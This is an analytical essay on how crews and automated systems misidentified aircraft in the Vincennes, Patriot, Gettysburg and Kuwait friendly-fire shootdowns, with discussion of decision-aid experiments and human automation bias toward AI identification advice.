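The crew has to challenge the aircraft, wait for an answer, query its transponder, consult a superior and prepare a missile in the same few minutes. Rogers also had to deal with the boats. Crist wrote that Rogers learned of the possible threat about four minutes before he decided to fire, but actually had less than one minute to decide.

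A crew depends more on its expectations when it has little time. In ten minutes it may collect enough evidence to correct a bad starting estimate, but in one minute it can learn little. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the contact is outside the limit and new evidence may arrive, and Rogers did wait when he let the aircraft pass 20 miles. At the limit, the crew must either fire or accept the risk of an attack, however little it has learned.

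Some checks are quick enough to be worth making even then. If a steady climb is ten times as likely for an airliner as for an attacker, taking a few seconds to confirm one would lower the probability of an attack from 55% to 11% for the contact in the table. Crowe thought it impossible to double-check every piece of data in the heat of battle, but he wrote that a senior officer should confirm important reports, such as one of a descent, especially when they arrive just as the captain is about to fire. This seems right, because the reports most worth checking are those that could move the estimate across the threshold.

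### The psychologists' testimony

In late 1988 several psychologists testified about the Vincennes to the House Armed Services Committee on behalf of the American Psychological Association. Squires (1988) reported in *Peril for Pilots* that Richard Nisbett of the University of Michigan thought errors like the crew's were predictable and that training could reduce many of them. Nisbett told the committee that under stress "people may treat other people's judgments as fact", so one mistaken report can look like several.

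Richard Pew, who managed a psychology department at a research company, pointed to the crew's constant switching between tasks. People make more errors when they leave one job unfinished to start another, because they have to remember where they were. This fits the transponder error well, since the identification supervisor had to remember to move the range gate. He could have made that mistake without expecting an attack, though expecting one may have made the result easier to believe.

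Robert Helmreich of the University of Texas was struck by how many military people thought stress did not affect them. He argued that a crew aware of the effects of stress is more likely to avoid them. He also argued that the men on the Vincennes should have double-checked what was happening, though not to the point of stopping to reread the manual.

Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how experienced people make decisions, also described the hearing, in a passage Collins quotes in *Gary Klein on confirmation bias in heuristics and biases research*. Klein writes that two of the five experts on the panel blamed faulty decision making, and that one of them spoke of expectancy bias, the tendency to see what one expects even when something else is there. That expert cited a 1949 experiment in which Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman briefly flashed playing cards at people and asked them to name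 each one. Some cards had the wrong color, such as a black jack of diamonds. People still called it the jack of diamonds and noticed nothing odd.

The experiment shows that expectation can change what people report seeing, but its conditions only partly match those on the Vincennes. Participants saw each card only briefly, whereas the altitude stayed on the operators' panels and kept updating. To mistake a climb for a descent, an operator had to misread a number, misremember the previous one or not look. An operator who glances at a panel between other tasks may be in much the same position as someone shown a card for an instant, but the experiment cannot show that this happened on the Vincennes.

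The Navy psychiatrist and physiologist who proposed scenario fulfillment, the idea that the coordinator had unconsciously made the data fit an attack, arrived in Bahrain after the formal hearing had closed. They were also cautious, writing only that the concept could apply. Crist found it the most reasonable explanation available. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Friend or Foe* (1989) quotes Fogarty's similar conclusion that combat stress "may have played a significant role". Neither Fogarty nor the medical experts could test this explanation against the one Dotterway favored, that the crew had confused two aircraft.

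### How crews performed in simulators

Crist wanted the Navy to study stress in ships' command centers and to include it in battle simulations. The Office of Naval Research later sponsored a program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. Before its researchers built a new display, they watched crews work without one.

*Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins and Kowalski, 1993) describes ten teams working at six linked workstations that simulated the combat center of an Aegis cruiser. After about an hour of training on the equipment, each team went through three scenarios set in the Persian Gulf, where a real crew may have 120 to 180 ordinary contacts on its displays at once. In each scenario, at least one threat of uncertain origin approached and did not respond to warnings. The researchers did not define a correct outcome. The aircraft eventually flew away, as aircraft sent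 to watch or harass a ship usually do.

After each run, an expert observer recorded the team's errors. The total was 148:

- 33 times, a team lost track of the overall tactical situation.
- 21 times, nobody acted on information that a team member had passed on.
- 15 times, a team was slow to detect or respond to a contact that mattered.
- 11 times, a team failed to inform its superiors.
- Six times, a team did not verify a track that someone had reported.

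Teams lost the tactical picture 18 times in a single scenario and 15 times in the other four combined, so the errors depended a good deal on the situation. The researchers also found that members of a team had repeatedly used a neutral aircraft's track number in place of a hostile one's while passing information and giving orders. Rogers blamed a confusion of this kind for the reports about Iran Air 655. The simulator results show that crews can make this mistake even in an exercise, with nobody shooting at them, but they do not show that Rogers was right.

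Few teams did much to test whether an unidentified aircraft was hostile. A ship can change course and see whether the aircraft turns to follow, which would be good evidence of an attack, but only one team tried this. A few teams pointed a fire-control radar at the aircraft, but mostly because they were preparing to shoot. Hutchins and Kowalski thought crews should take every such step before firing. A crew that only watches and waits may use up its four minutes without learning anything that would distinguish an attacker from an airliner.

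These results are better evidence of how crews go wrong than of how often they shoot at the wrong aircraft. The scenarios were deliberately ambiguous, the equipment was unfamiliar, and the teams seemed to improve with practice. No comparison group worked under calm conditions, so the tally cannot be used to separate the effects of stress and inexperience. For later experiments, the researchers planned to fill the four supporting positions with their own trained staff, because poor support had led some experienced officers to make mistakes. This would make the teams easier to compare, but it would also remove from the experiment much of what went wrong on the Vincennes.

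Klein and like-minded researchers argue that experienced people under time pressure rarely list their options and compare them. They recognize a familiar kind of situation, which suggests what to do, and may imagine how events would unfold to test the idea. This is fast, and a crew with three minutes could hardly do much else. But someone who has recognized the wrong situation may explain away whatever does not fit. A crew expecting an attack may, for example, take a civil transponder code for a fighter's disguise and radio silence for a refusal to answer.

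Experiments with officers who operated the Army's Patriot missile system suggest that such reinterpretation occurs. Adelman and Bresnick (1995), in *Examining the Effect of Information Sequence*, used the Patriot simulators at Fort Bliss in Texas to present the same information to officers in different orders. Under certain conditions, the order changed how the officers identified the aircraft and what they decided about engaging it.

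Adelman's *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing* found the effect in two-person teams as well as in individuals, so a second officer did not remove it. People kept their earlier impression if they could explain away the latest item of information, and otherwise gave that item more weight.

Under Bayes' rule, the order in which a crew learns the same facts should make no difference, since multiplying by 12 and then by 10 gives the same result as the reverse. But the order of an aircraft's actions can itself be evidence, because an aircraft that leaves a safe corridor and then returns has behaved differently from one that flies in the corridor and then leaves. If the officers assumed the reports followed the order of the aircraft's actions, some of their changes of mind may have been reasonable.

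Poor communications may make people rely even more on their first impression. *Communication Interrupt Effects on Tactical Decisions* reports that observers of fleet exercises found crews often delayed decisions and ignored other relevant sources when information was unreliable. By Iran's account, the operator near Tehran was in a similar position when his message did not get through.

### Whether hindsight makes the crews look biased

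Klein objected to the diagnosis of expectancy bias that the panel's experts had given Congress. He reckoned that if Rogers had held fire and an F-14 had attacked, they would have accused the crew of ignoring the base rate, because 83% of the 150 challenges that US ships had issued in the previous month went to Iranian military aircraft. "No one can win", he wrote, because a crew that is wrong can be blamed either for acting on its expectations or for neglecting them. Such a diagnosis doesn't explain why the crew made one mistake rather than the other.

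*Iran crisis* (2020), published by the London defense institute RUSI two days after the crash near Tehran, suggested that confirmation bias might have contributed. Iran had not yet admitted firing, and nobody outside the country knew what the operator had seen. If Iran's later account of the misaligned display is correct, the display could have misled him about where the airliner came from even without any bias.

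In *Perspectives on Human Error*, Woods and Cook argue more broadly against blaming individuals too quickly. Their first example is the astronomer Nevil Maskelyne, who fired his assistant in 1796 because the assistant's observations differed from his own. Another astronomer, Friedrich Bessel, later studied the case and found systematic causes for the imprecision. Woods and Cook use the term local rationality for the idea that people's actions usually make sense given what they know, what they are attending to and what they are trying to do. Rogers' decision looks much more reasonable in this light, because he believed people he trusted when they told him that a fighter was descending toward his ship.

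Klein's choice of base rate is weaker. Collins was not sure that the share of challenged aircraft was the right figure. Crews challenge the contacts that worry them, so the figure does not describe air traffic in general. Iranian military aircraft were also usually not attacking. On 2 July the US warship Halsey warned away an F-14 without shooting at it. The 83% comes to about 125 aircraft, and even if one of them had been attacking, the rate would have been under 1%. The gun battle was a reason to think the danger was greater on 3 July, but the record of challenges does not show how much greater.

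Klein also doubted that trained men would distort unambiguous numbers. In his view, the crew put off firing until the last moment for fear of making a mistake, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were simply eager to see an attack. But a crew reluctant to fire can still misread a display.

Bayes' rule partly resolves the dilemma that Klein described. A crew should use its expectations once, to set the starting estimate, and not again to decide what its instruments show. Suppose the contact with a 57% probability of attack is climbing steadily, and that a steady climb is four times as likely for an airliner as for an attacker. If the crew reads the climb correctly, its estimate falls to 25%. If it expects a descent, believes it sees one and counts it as four times as likely for an attacker, its estimate rises to 84%.

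Critics can identify this second error without knowing how the encounter ended. The report of a descent would have been false even if the aircraft had been an F-14, because the altitude on the panel was rising. Crist made a similar distinction in 1988. He thought Rogers had made the correct decision on the facts available to him, but he criticized the officer beside Rogers for passing on the report without checking the altitude displayed in front of him.

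## Friendly aircraft shot down: Patriot in 2003 and the cases of 2024 and 2026

On the Vincennes, the computer had the right altitude, but people reported the wrong one. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft after the computer misidentified them and people accepted the error. The first shootdown killed the two-man crew of a British Tornado, and the second killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

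Friendly jets should be easier to protect than airliners because they can answer an encrypted IFF query. Yet friendly jets were shot down in December 2024 and March 2026, when people made the decision to fire. Together with the Patriot cases of 2003, these cases allow a rough comparison between identification by software and by people, although the two are hard to separate.

### An automatic mode designed for nuclear war

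A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers. According to MIT Technology Review, the battery's computer classifies what the radar detects and shows the results to the operators as icons. The system needs an operator's authorization to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years. He thinks this much automation suited Safeguard because commanders would accept large risks in a nuclear war. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and a false classification is much more likely. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews in its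 guidance not to use the automatic mode.

Crews began using it in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step of an engagement. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft in that war. The Army still came home very confident in the system, and then cut its crews' training and experience level. An Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) acknowledged that Patriot officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of their skill at keeping track of aircraft.

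### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the findings of a board of inquiry, which had the jet's data recorder and witness statements from both countries.

The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles. When the Tornado began its descent, its flight path met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes on radar signals and so directly threatens an air defense crew. The criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those known to be in Iraq. The symbol on the crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.

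The battery queried the contact by IFF and got no reply, although its equipment for encrypted queries (Mode 4) was working. The board concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the battery did not have the Mode 1 codes loaded. The board counted this as a contributory factor, though a power failure might have prevented the Tornado from replying in that mode too.

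The lack of a reply was one of the computer's criteria for classifying a target as a hostile missile. According to the board, a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the classification. An airliner cannot send one, so only its speed and flight path could have kept it from meeting the same criteria.

The crew had about a minute to decide. The Cove, a professional development site of the Australian Army, gives three minutes from the classification to the Tornado's destruction, but that includes the missile's flight. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the contact as its path changed. But waiting was hard to justify when the contact appeared to be a missile aimed at their radar. The crew fired and hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet.

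The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defense, and the board found that the crew had complied. The false label mattered because Patriot units had no assigned role against aircraft in this war. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, the physicist Theodore Postol argued that there was no reason to fire at any airplane because Iraq's air force was grounded. The rules already came close to ruling out such fire, but they could not protect an airplane that the computer had mislabeled as a missile.

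The crew could also reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery, because their own battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The board thought a wider air picture would have made the crew more likely to recognize the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

Accounts differ on how much the crew did themselves. Hawley blames the automatic mode for both shootdowns, but the Ministry of Defence says the crew launched the missile. Either way, a person could have prevented the shot, but had only a minute to do so, and the screen showed an incoming missile.

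### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders apparently wanted targets checked again before any shot, so batteries put their launchers on standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode, but no launcher would fire until someone returned it to "ready".

On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the several batteries he supervised to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for a shot, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know about the setting or forgot it under pressure. The identification supervisor on the Vincennes had made a similar mistake in 1988, when he forgot to move the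 range gate.

Two Patriot missiles brought down Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18 as he was returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk, according to The Register (2004). Hawley believes nobody aimed at White. The newer type of Patriot missile switches on its own seeker as it nears its target, and he thinks the seeker found no ballistic missile and picked up the F/A-18 instead. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US secretary of defense, instead describes the error as if the system had classified the jet as a ballistic missile. It also cautions that investigators often lacked the data to determine exact causes.

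If Hawley is right, a working transponder might not have saved White. A query about the false track would have received no reply because no aircraft was there, and a reply from the F/A-18 would have belonged to a different contact. Hawley does not report whether anyone queried the F/A-18 or how long the director had to decide.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and that the board was judging with hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

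The Air Force then withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defense. A battery needed specific permission for every shot, and a ballistic missile often arrives before permission can be given. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so the restriction did no harm, but in a longer war it could have meant fewer false alarms and more missed missiles.

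### Two shootdowns in millions of observations

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defense a substantial success. Patriot units fired at all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and stopped eight and probably the ninth. The board also counted a third friendly-fire incident, in which a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that someone had mistaken for an enemy missile system.

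Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the 30 days of the campaign, and there were about 60 Patriot fire units in the region. The board estimated that these units had millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft. It did not publish a calculation, but if every unit had observed every flight once, there would have been 2.46 million observations (41,000 × 60). No unit could have seen every flight, but a unit might have assessed the same aircraft many times as its course changed.

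Suppose one observation in a million leads to a shot at a friendly aircraft. Over 2.46 million observations, the expected number of shots is about 2.5. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−2.46), or about 91%. To reduce that probability to 10%, the error rate would have to fall to about one in 23 million.

The errors were probably not independent. A jet with a broken transponder is at risk from every battery it passes, and an overly broad criterion affects every battery that uses it. Fixing one fault can therefore remove many chances for error.

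Patriot's record looks very different depending on what one counts:

| What one counts | Total | Friendly aircraft shot down | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible observations of friendly aircraft | 2.46 million | 2 | 1 in 1.2 million |
| Coalition flights | 41,000 | 2 | 1 in 20,500 |
| Patriot engagements | 11 | 2 | 1 in 5.5 |

An instructor could truthfully have told a crew that the software almost never mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile, yet 18% of the engagements destroyed a friendly aircraft. The two figures differ because enemy missiles had a low base rate, which Bayes' rule takes into account. There were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. A crew deciding whether to fire most needs the figure in the last row, and will trust the label too much if it hears only the one in the first row.

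The board's first recommendation was to repair Mode 4, which had "performed very poorly" in Iraq and in many earlier exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had already fixed it. It also wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft, better links between air defense systems, and more control for the operators. It accepted that crews would need largely automatic operation against a heavy missile attack, but thought it unsuited to this war, with nine missiles among 41,000 flights.

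### Training crews to trust the system

The British inquiry found that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and taught them to recognize generic threats rather than spot false alarms. The Defense Science Board also found that operators had learned to trust the software. Hawley is the harshest of the three, but he is not neutral, since he had warned the Army about the automatic mode in 1992 and felt that the shootdowns had proved him right. But both inquiries support his main criticism.

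Hawley thinks training is only part of the problem, because people are bad at supervising a machine that is nearly always right. They have little to do for long periods, lose track of the wider situation and must then take over within moments. Major General Michael Vane, the Army's commander at Fort Bliss, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concluded that a highly automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if the rules require human control.

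Laboratory studies have found automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without the checking that other evidence calls for. It is less clear that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado showed this bias. The crew had no wider air picture, had received no reply to its IFF query, and had about a minute to act. Little of the evidence available to it contradicted the system's label. The Army fits the description better, because it still taught its crews to trust the system after years of exercises had shown that Mode 4 was unreliable.

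*Machine Failing* (2024), an article on military accidents, attributes both the Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns partly to how armed forces buy and develop software. The 2003 error can be traced to people, who had chosen the broad missile criteria long before the Tornado took off. The crew had no realistic way to revise those criteria in a minute.

The Army later added more oversight of decisions to fire and taught crews how to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short and that crews made similar errors in tests whenever events departed from the script.

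### The Gettysburg, 2024

The US cruiser Gettysburg, an Aegis ship of the same class as the Vincennes, shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier Harry S. Truman over the Red Sea early on 22 December 2024. In this case the captain decided to fire. A year later the Navy published a heavily redacted investigation, which Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes in detail.

The carrier's jets had attacked Houthi forces in Yemen that evening, and the Houthis responded with drones and missiles sooner than the Navy expected. Commanders reassigned some of the returning jets to defend the ships, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain. Link 16, the data link that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been down for about three hours. People on the Gettysburg came to believe all the friendly aircraft had landed.

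The cruiser's IFF system was also faulty. According to The Washington Times (2025), operators who had just come on shift did not know this, and the returning jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the ship had reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and that a radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar. The crew identified the first jet as a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile. Neither outlet explains how the crew came to identify an unknown contact as a missile.

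The Gettysburg fired two SM-2 missiles within about a minute. The two people in the first jet watched the missile turn toward them and ejected just before it hit. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind another F/A-18. The ship's crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us", but the officer on watch for the carrier's group did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

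The investigators blamed the captain most. They called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", as Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports, and found that the crew had relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The Navy said the captain's departure in January 2025 was on schedule, according to *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident* (2025).

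The investigators judged the Gettysburg's captain by all the information available to the ship, and held that he could have understood and reduced the problems with the equipment and the crew. This was a stricter standard than Fogarty had applied in 1988, when he judged Captain Rogers by the information that had reached him. Under the stricter standard, the correct altitude on the Vincennes' displays would have counted against Rogers.

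Individual blame explains only part of the Gettysburg case. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), emphasized a lack of joint training between the cruiser and the rest of the group. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. A Navy official told reporters that the IFF software problem also affected other ships, and another said that the Navy had since spent over $55 million correcting defects in Aegis.

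In both cases a person decided to fire, but relied on machines that were not working properly. In 2003, the Patriot crew's computer wrongly labeled the aircraft hostile. The Gettysburg's crew did not get the friendly label that a working IFF system would probably have given them, so they judged the aircraft by what they expected to see. Both crews assumed that their equipment would have identified a friendly aircraft.

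### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026

Three US F-15E jets were shot down over Kuwait on the morning of 2 March 2026, during the American campaign against Iran. All six crew members ejected and survived. US Central Command said that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot the jets down by mistake while Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking.

The Wall Street Journal then reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles, one at each jet. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026) describes this report and says Central Command declined to comment on whether Kuwaiti planes were involved because the incident was under investigation. According to Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ*, the Journal relied on three sources familiar with the first findings, and Reuters could not verify their account. The official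 statement does not necessarily contradict the Journal's report, because "air defenses" can include fighters.

Later reports confirm that it was friendly fire but do not clearly establish who fired. In June, CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) still called it a Kuwaiti friendly-fire incident. In September, Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reported that the US Congressional Research Service listed the three jets as friendly-fire losses. Neither government appears to have published findings from an investigation into the decision to fire.

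The reported circumstances resemble those of the airliner cases. Shortly before the shootdown, an Iranian drone had killed six US troops at a Kuwaiti port. Kuwaiti forces were on high alert and declared the F-15Es hostile when the jets appeared on radar, according to the Journal's sources as relayed by Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026).

If a fighter pilot did fire, it matters whether he was close enough to recognize the jets by sight or relied on radar or a controller's word. If a controller had already labeled the three jets hostile, the pilot may not have checked independently. All three losses could then have resulted from one false identification, and counting them as three separate human errors would be misleading.

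### The decisions nobody counted

These cases don't show whether people or machines identify aircraft better. A comparison would require knowing how many attackers and how many harmless aircraft each had to judge, and how often each was right. The Defense Science Board's figures allow a rough estimate for Patriot in 2003, but there is no comparable count for the Gettysburg or for Kuwait.

The missing numbers could reverse the comparison. Suppose a ship's crew wrongly fired at two friendly aircraft. If 500 friendly aircraft had come near the ship, the crew's error rate per flight would be 82 times Patriot's. If 500,000 had, it would be about a twelfth of Patriot's. A crew that never fires has no false alarms, so a fair comparison also requires that the crew stopped a similar share of real attackers.

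Even with complete counts, the comparison would not be entirely fair. Patriot crews were defending against ballistic missiles, which leave very little time to react, while the Gettysburg's crew were looking for drones and cruise missiles among their own returning jets. Commanders tend to give machines the decisions that people are too slow to make, so a higher error rate for machines could reflect a harder task.

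The published cases are also unrepresentative, because armed forces investigate a shootdown far more thoroughly than a correct decision or a near miss. The close calls with Patriot in 1991 are known only from anecdotes. The third jet that the Gettysburg's crew targeted is known because investigators were already examining what happened to the other two.

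## What experiments show about decision aids and reliance on automation

Simulators let researchers count decisions that shootdown investigators never see, including those in which a crew rightly held fire. Researchers can also present the same contacts to people with and without a machine's help. The US Navy began such experiments after the shootdown of Iran Air 655, using a display that rearranged the available data. More recently, researchers have tested how people respond when an AI labels an aircraft as friendly or hostile.

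### A display built after the Vincennes

The Navy's Tactical Decision Making Under Stress program responded to two opposite errors. In 1987 the captain of the Stark held fire on an aircraft that then attacked his ship, and in 1988 Captain Rogers fired on an airliner, so the new display was meant to reduce both missed threats and false alarms.

*Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) describes an analysis of 14 real incidents in which officers made 183 decisions. In 103 of these, an officer was working out what was happening. About 87% of the time he did this by matching the situation to a familiar kind, and otherwise by building a story to explain conflicting facts. When deciding what to do, officers compared several options only about 5% of the time. The researchers therefore designed their display to help officers understand a contact,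 and left the choice of response largely to them.

They also tested six pairs of naval officers on simulated versions of the existing displays. In each pair, one officer acted as captain and the other as tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons and sensors for the captain. Each pair worked through four scenarios of about 25 minutes, with 11 to 14 contacts that needed attention. The researchers counted an average of 14 tactically significant errors, with a range of nine to 22. The officers took only half of the actions the rules of engagement required.

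*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that officers in the program's early tests sometimes misremembered whether a contact was climbing or descending. In the prototype display, an arrow beside each contact's altitude showed whether the contact was climbing, descending or flying level. A separate panel plotted altitude against distance from the ship and replayed a contact's path whenever an officer selected it, so he did not have to compare readings from memory.

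Another panel listed the evidence for and against treating the contact as a threat, the missing information, and the assumptions an officer would have to make. To consider an aircraft a threat, for example, he might have to assume that it was armed, which a friendly pilot could check by flying closer. The designers hoped that seeing the contrary evidence would make officers less likely to cling to a first impression.

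The designers wanted to support decisions without automating them, but the prototype ranked contacts by priority and proposed a threat assessment. This brought it close to the second degree of automation, in which a machine recommends and a person acts.

### Eight teams with and without the prototype

Morrison and colleagues tested an earlier, similar version with eight expert teams. Each team played two scenarios with the prototype and two without it, and the researchers varied the order. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions with many ambiguous contacts and little time.

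At set moments, the researchers asked the officers which contacts mattered most and compared their answers with those of five independent experts. With the prototype, officers named significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario. Late in the scenario, the prototype made no difference, perhaps because the danger was obvious by then. Teams with the prototype were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats and spent less time clarifying the situation by voice.

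This is fairly good evidence that the display helped crews avoid missing threats. It is much weaker evidence about false alarms, because none of the measures counted shots at harmless aircraft. The teams may have acted sooner because they understood the situation better, or because the display lowered their threshold for acting. They did not issue more warnings or point fire-control radars at more contacts, which is some evidence against a lowered threshold. Officers rated the evidence panel highly for avoiding mistaken attacks, but those opinions do not show that it prevented any.

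In the test of six pairs on existing displays, officers wrongly engaged only two aircraft, both Mirage fighters. The researchers treated these as errors because the officers had skipped required steps, and did not claim that the fighters were harmless. Eight teams would have been too few to show that a display reduces such rare errors, even if the errors had been counted. The researchers also lacked the resources to measure each panel's effect separately, so the experiment cannot show how much the information about altitude trends helped.

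*Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* (Johnston, Paris and Smith, 1999) described a planned final experiment that combined the display with about five and a half hours of training. It would compare eight six-person teams that had both with eight that had neither. This comparison can show whether the combination works, but not which of the two caused any improvement. Five other teams had used the display without the training in 1998, which could help separate the effects. Getting trained observers to agree on the scores had also been a major challenge, which is not surprising when a scenario has no clearly correct outcome.

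### When a person and a machine disagree

Officers using the prototype mostly had to interpret the data themselves. With an aid that simply labels an aircraft "enemy", the operator instead has to decide whether to believe the label. If he disagrees at first, he may accept correct advice, accept wrong advice, or reject correct advice. He may also rightly reject wrong advice, which is a common argument for keeping a person involved.

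Suppose that every contact is either a friend or an enemy, and that an operator working alone identifies 80 out of 100 correctly while the machine identifies 90. If their errors are independent, their first judgments compare as follows:

| Machine | Operator | Contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 72 |
| Right | Wrong | 18 |
| Wrong | Right | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 |

The operator and the machine disagree on 26 contacts, and the pair's accuracy depends on how he responds to those. If he always knew whose answer was right, the pair would identify 98 contacts correctly. If he always accepted the machine's answer, they would identify 90 correctly. If he could not tell which answer was right and accepted the machine's half the time, they would identify 85 correctly (72 + 9 + 4), fewer than the machine alone.

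To do better than the machine alone, the operator has to overrule more of its eight errors than of its 18 correct answers. This is hard because he is wrong in most of their disagreements. The pair can even do worse than the operator alone. If he accepted six of the eight wrong answers but only four of the 18 right ones, they would identify 78 contacts correctly (72 + 4 + 2).

The pair also gains less if the operator and the machine tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose both are wrong about eight contacts instead of two, perhaps because both rely on the same silent transponder. With individual scores still at 80 and 90, the pair would score only 92 even if it resolved every disagreement correctly.

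An aid's false alarms and misses can affect people differently. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* draws on Joachim Meyer's distinction between compliance, how people respond when an alarm sounds, and reliance, how they respond when it is silent. If an aid raises many false alarms, a crew may learn to ignore its warnings, including the correct ones. If it misses attackers, the crew may learn to distrust its silence and treat unmarked contacts, including airliners, as possible threats.

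### Aircraft identification in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how about 9,000 adults used advice when identifying aircraft. The participants lived in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. They looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's.

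Each participant completed five untimed practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with a time limit of ten or seven seconds. The pictures hid some of the aircraft's features partly or completely. After answering, most participants received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers attributed the advice to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. They randomized whether the advice was correct. In a ninth condition, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

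People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds where they received advice. They did so slightly more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. People who had identified every practice aircraft correctly changed their answer after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who had identified none.

Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice rose from 20% at the bottom of the index to 25% for people with a moderate background, then fell to 16% at the top. The researchers think that people who know a little about AI are overconfident in their understanding of it, while those who know more recognize its limits. The fall at the top is based on relatively few people, since three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31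 on a scale from zero to one.

These percentages measure how often people followed advice, whether or not they should have. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, or 53%, when guessing would have given 50%. People who are nearly guessing have good reason to listen to an adviser that is supposedly well tested, so changing their answers is not clear evidence of automation bias.

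A better test is whether people changed their answers when they should have. Horowitz and Kahn examined this among participants who had done poorly during practice. Those with little background in AI were right only about half the time when they changed an answer on an algorithm's advice, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most background. This suggests that people who know more about AI may be better at choosing which advice to accept, though they may also differ in other ways that help.

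The experiment could not show how much a good aid helps, because the advice was wrong about half the time. An adviser that the researchers described as extensively tested was no more accurate than one they described as still in training.

### West Point cadets in 2025

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice themselves, the cadets followed wrong advice an estimated 8.3% of the time and the civilians 18.2%.

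The new results partly confirm the old ones. Some people again accepted wrong advice that they could have checked. The cadets scored higher on the AI index than the civilians, 0.41 against 0.25, and were less easily misled, as the 2023 study would suggest. But once the researchers accounted for the difference between cadets and civilians, a person's background in AI did not significantly predict whether they followed wrong advice. The researchers tested for a steady increase or decrease, so they could have missed a rise followed by a fall.

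The cadets may have done better for reasons unrelated to AI. They identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, while the civilians identified 52%. The gap in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the groups also differed in military training and nationality, and the civilians had taken part three years earlier. Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove training made the difference.

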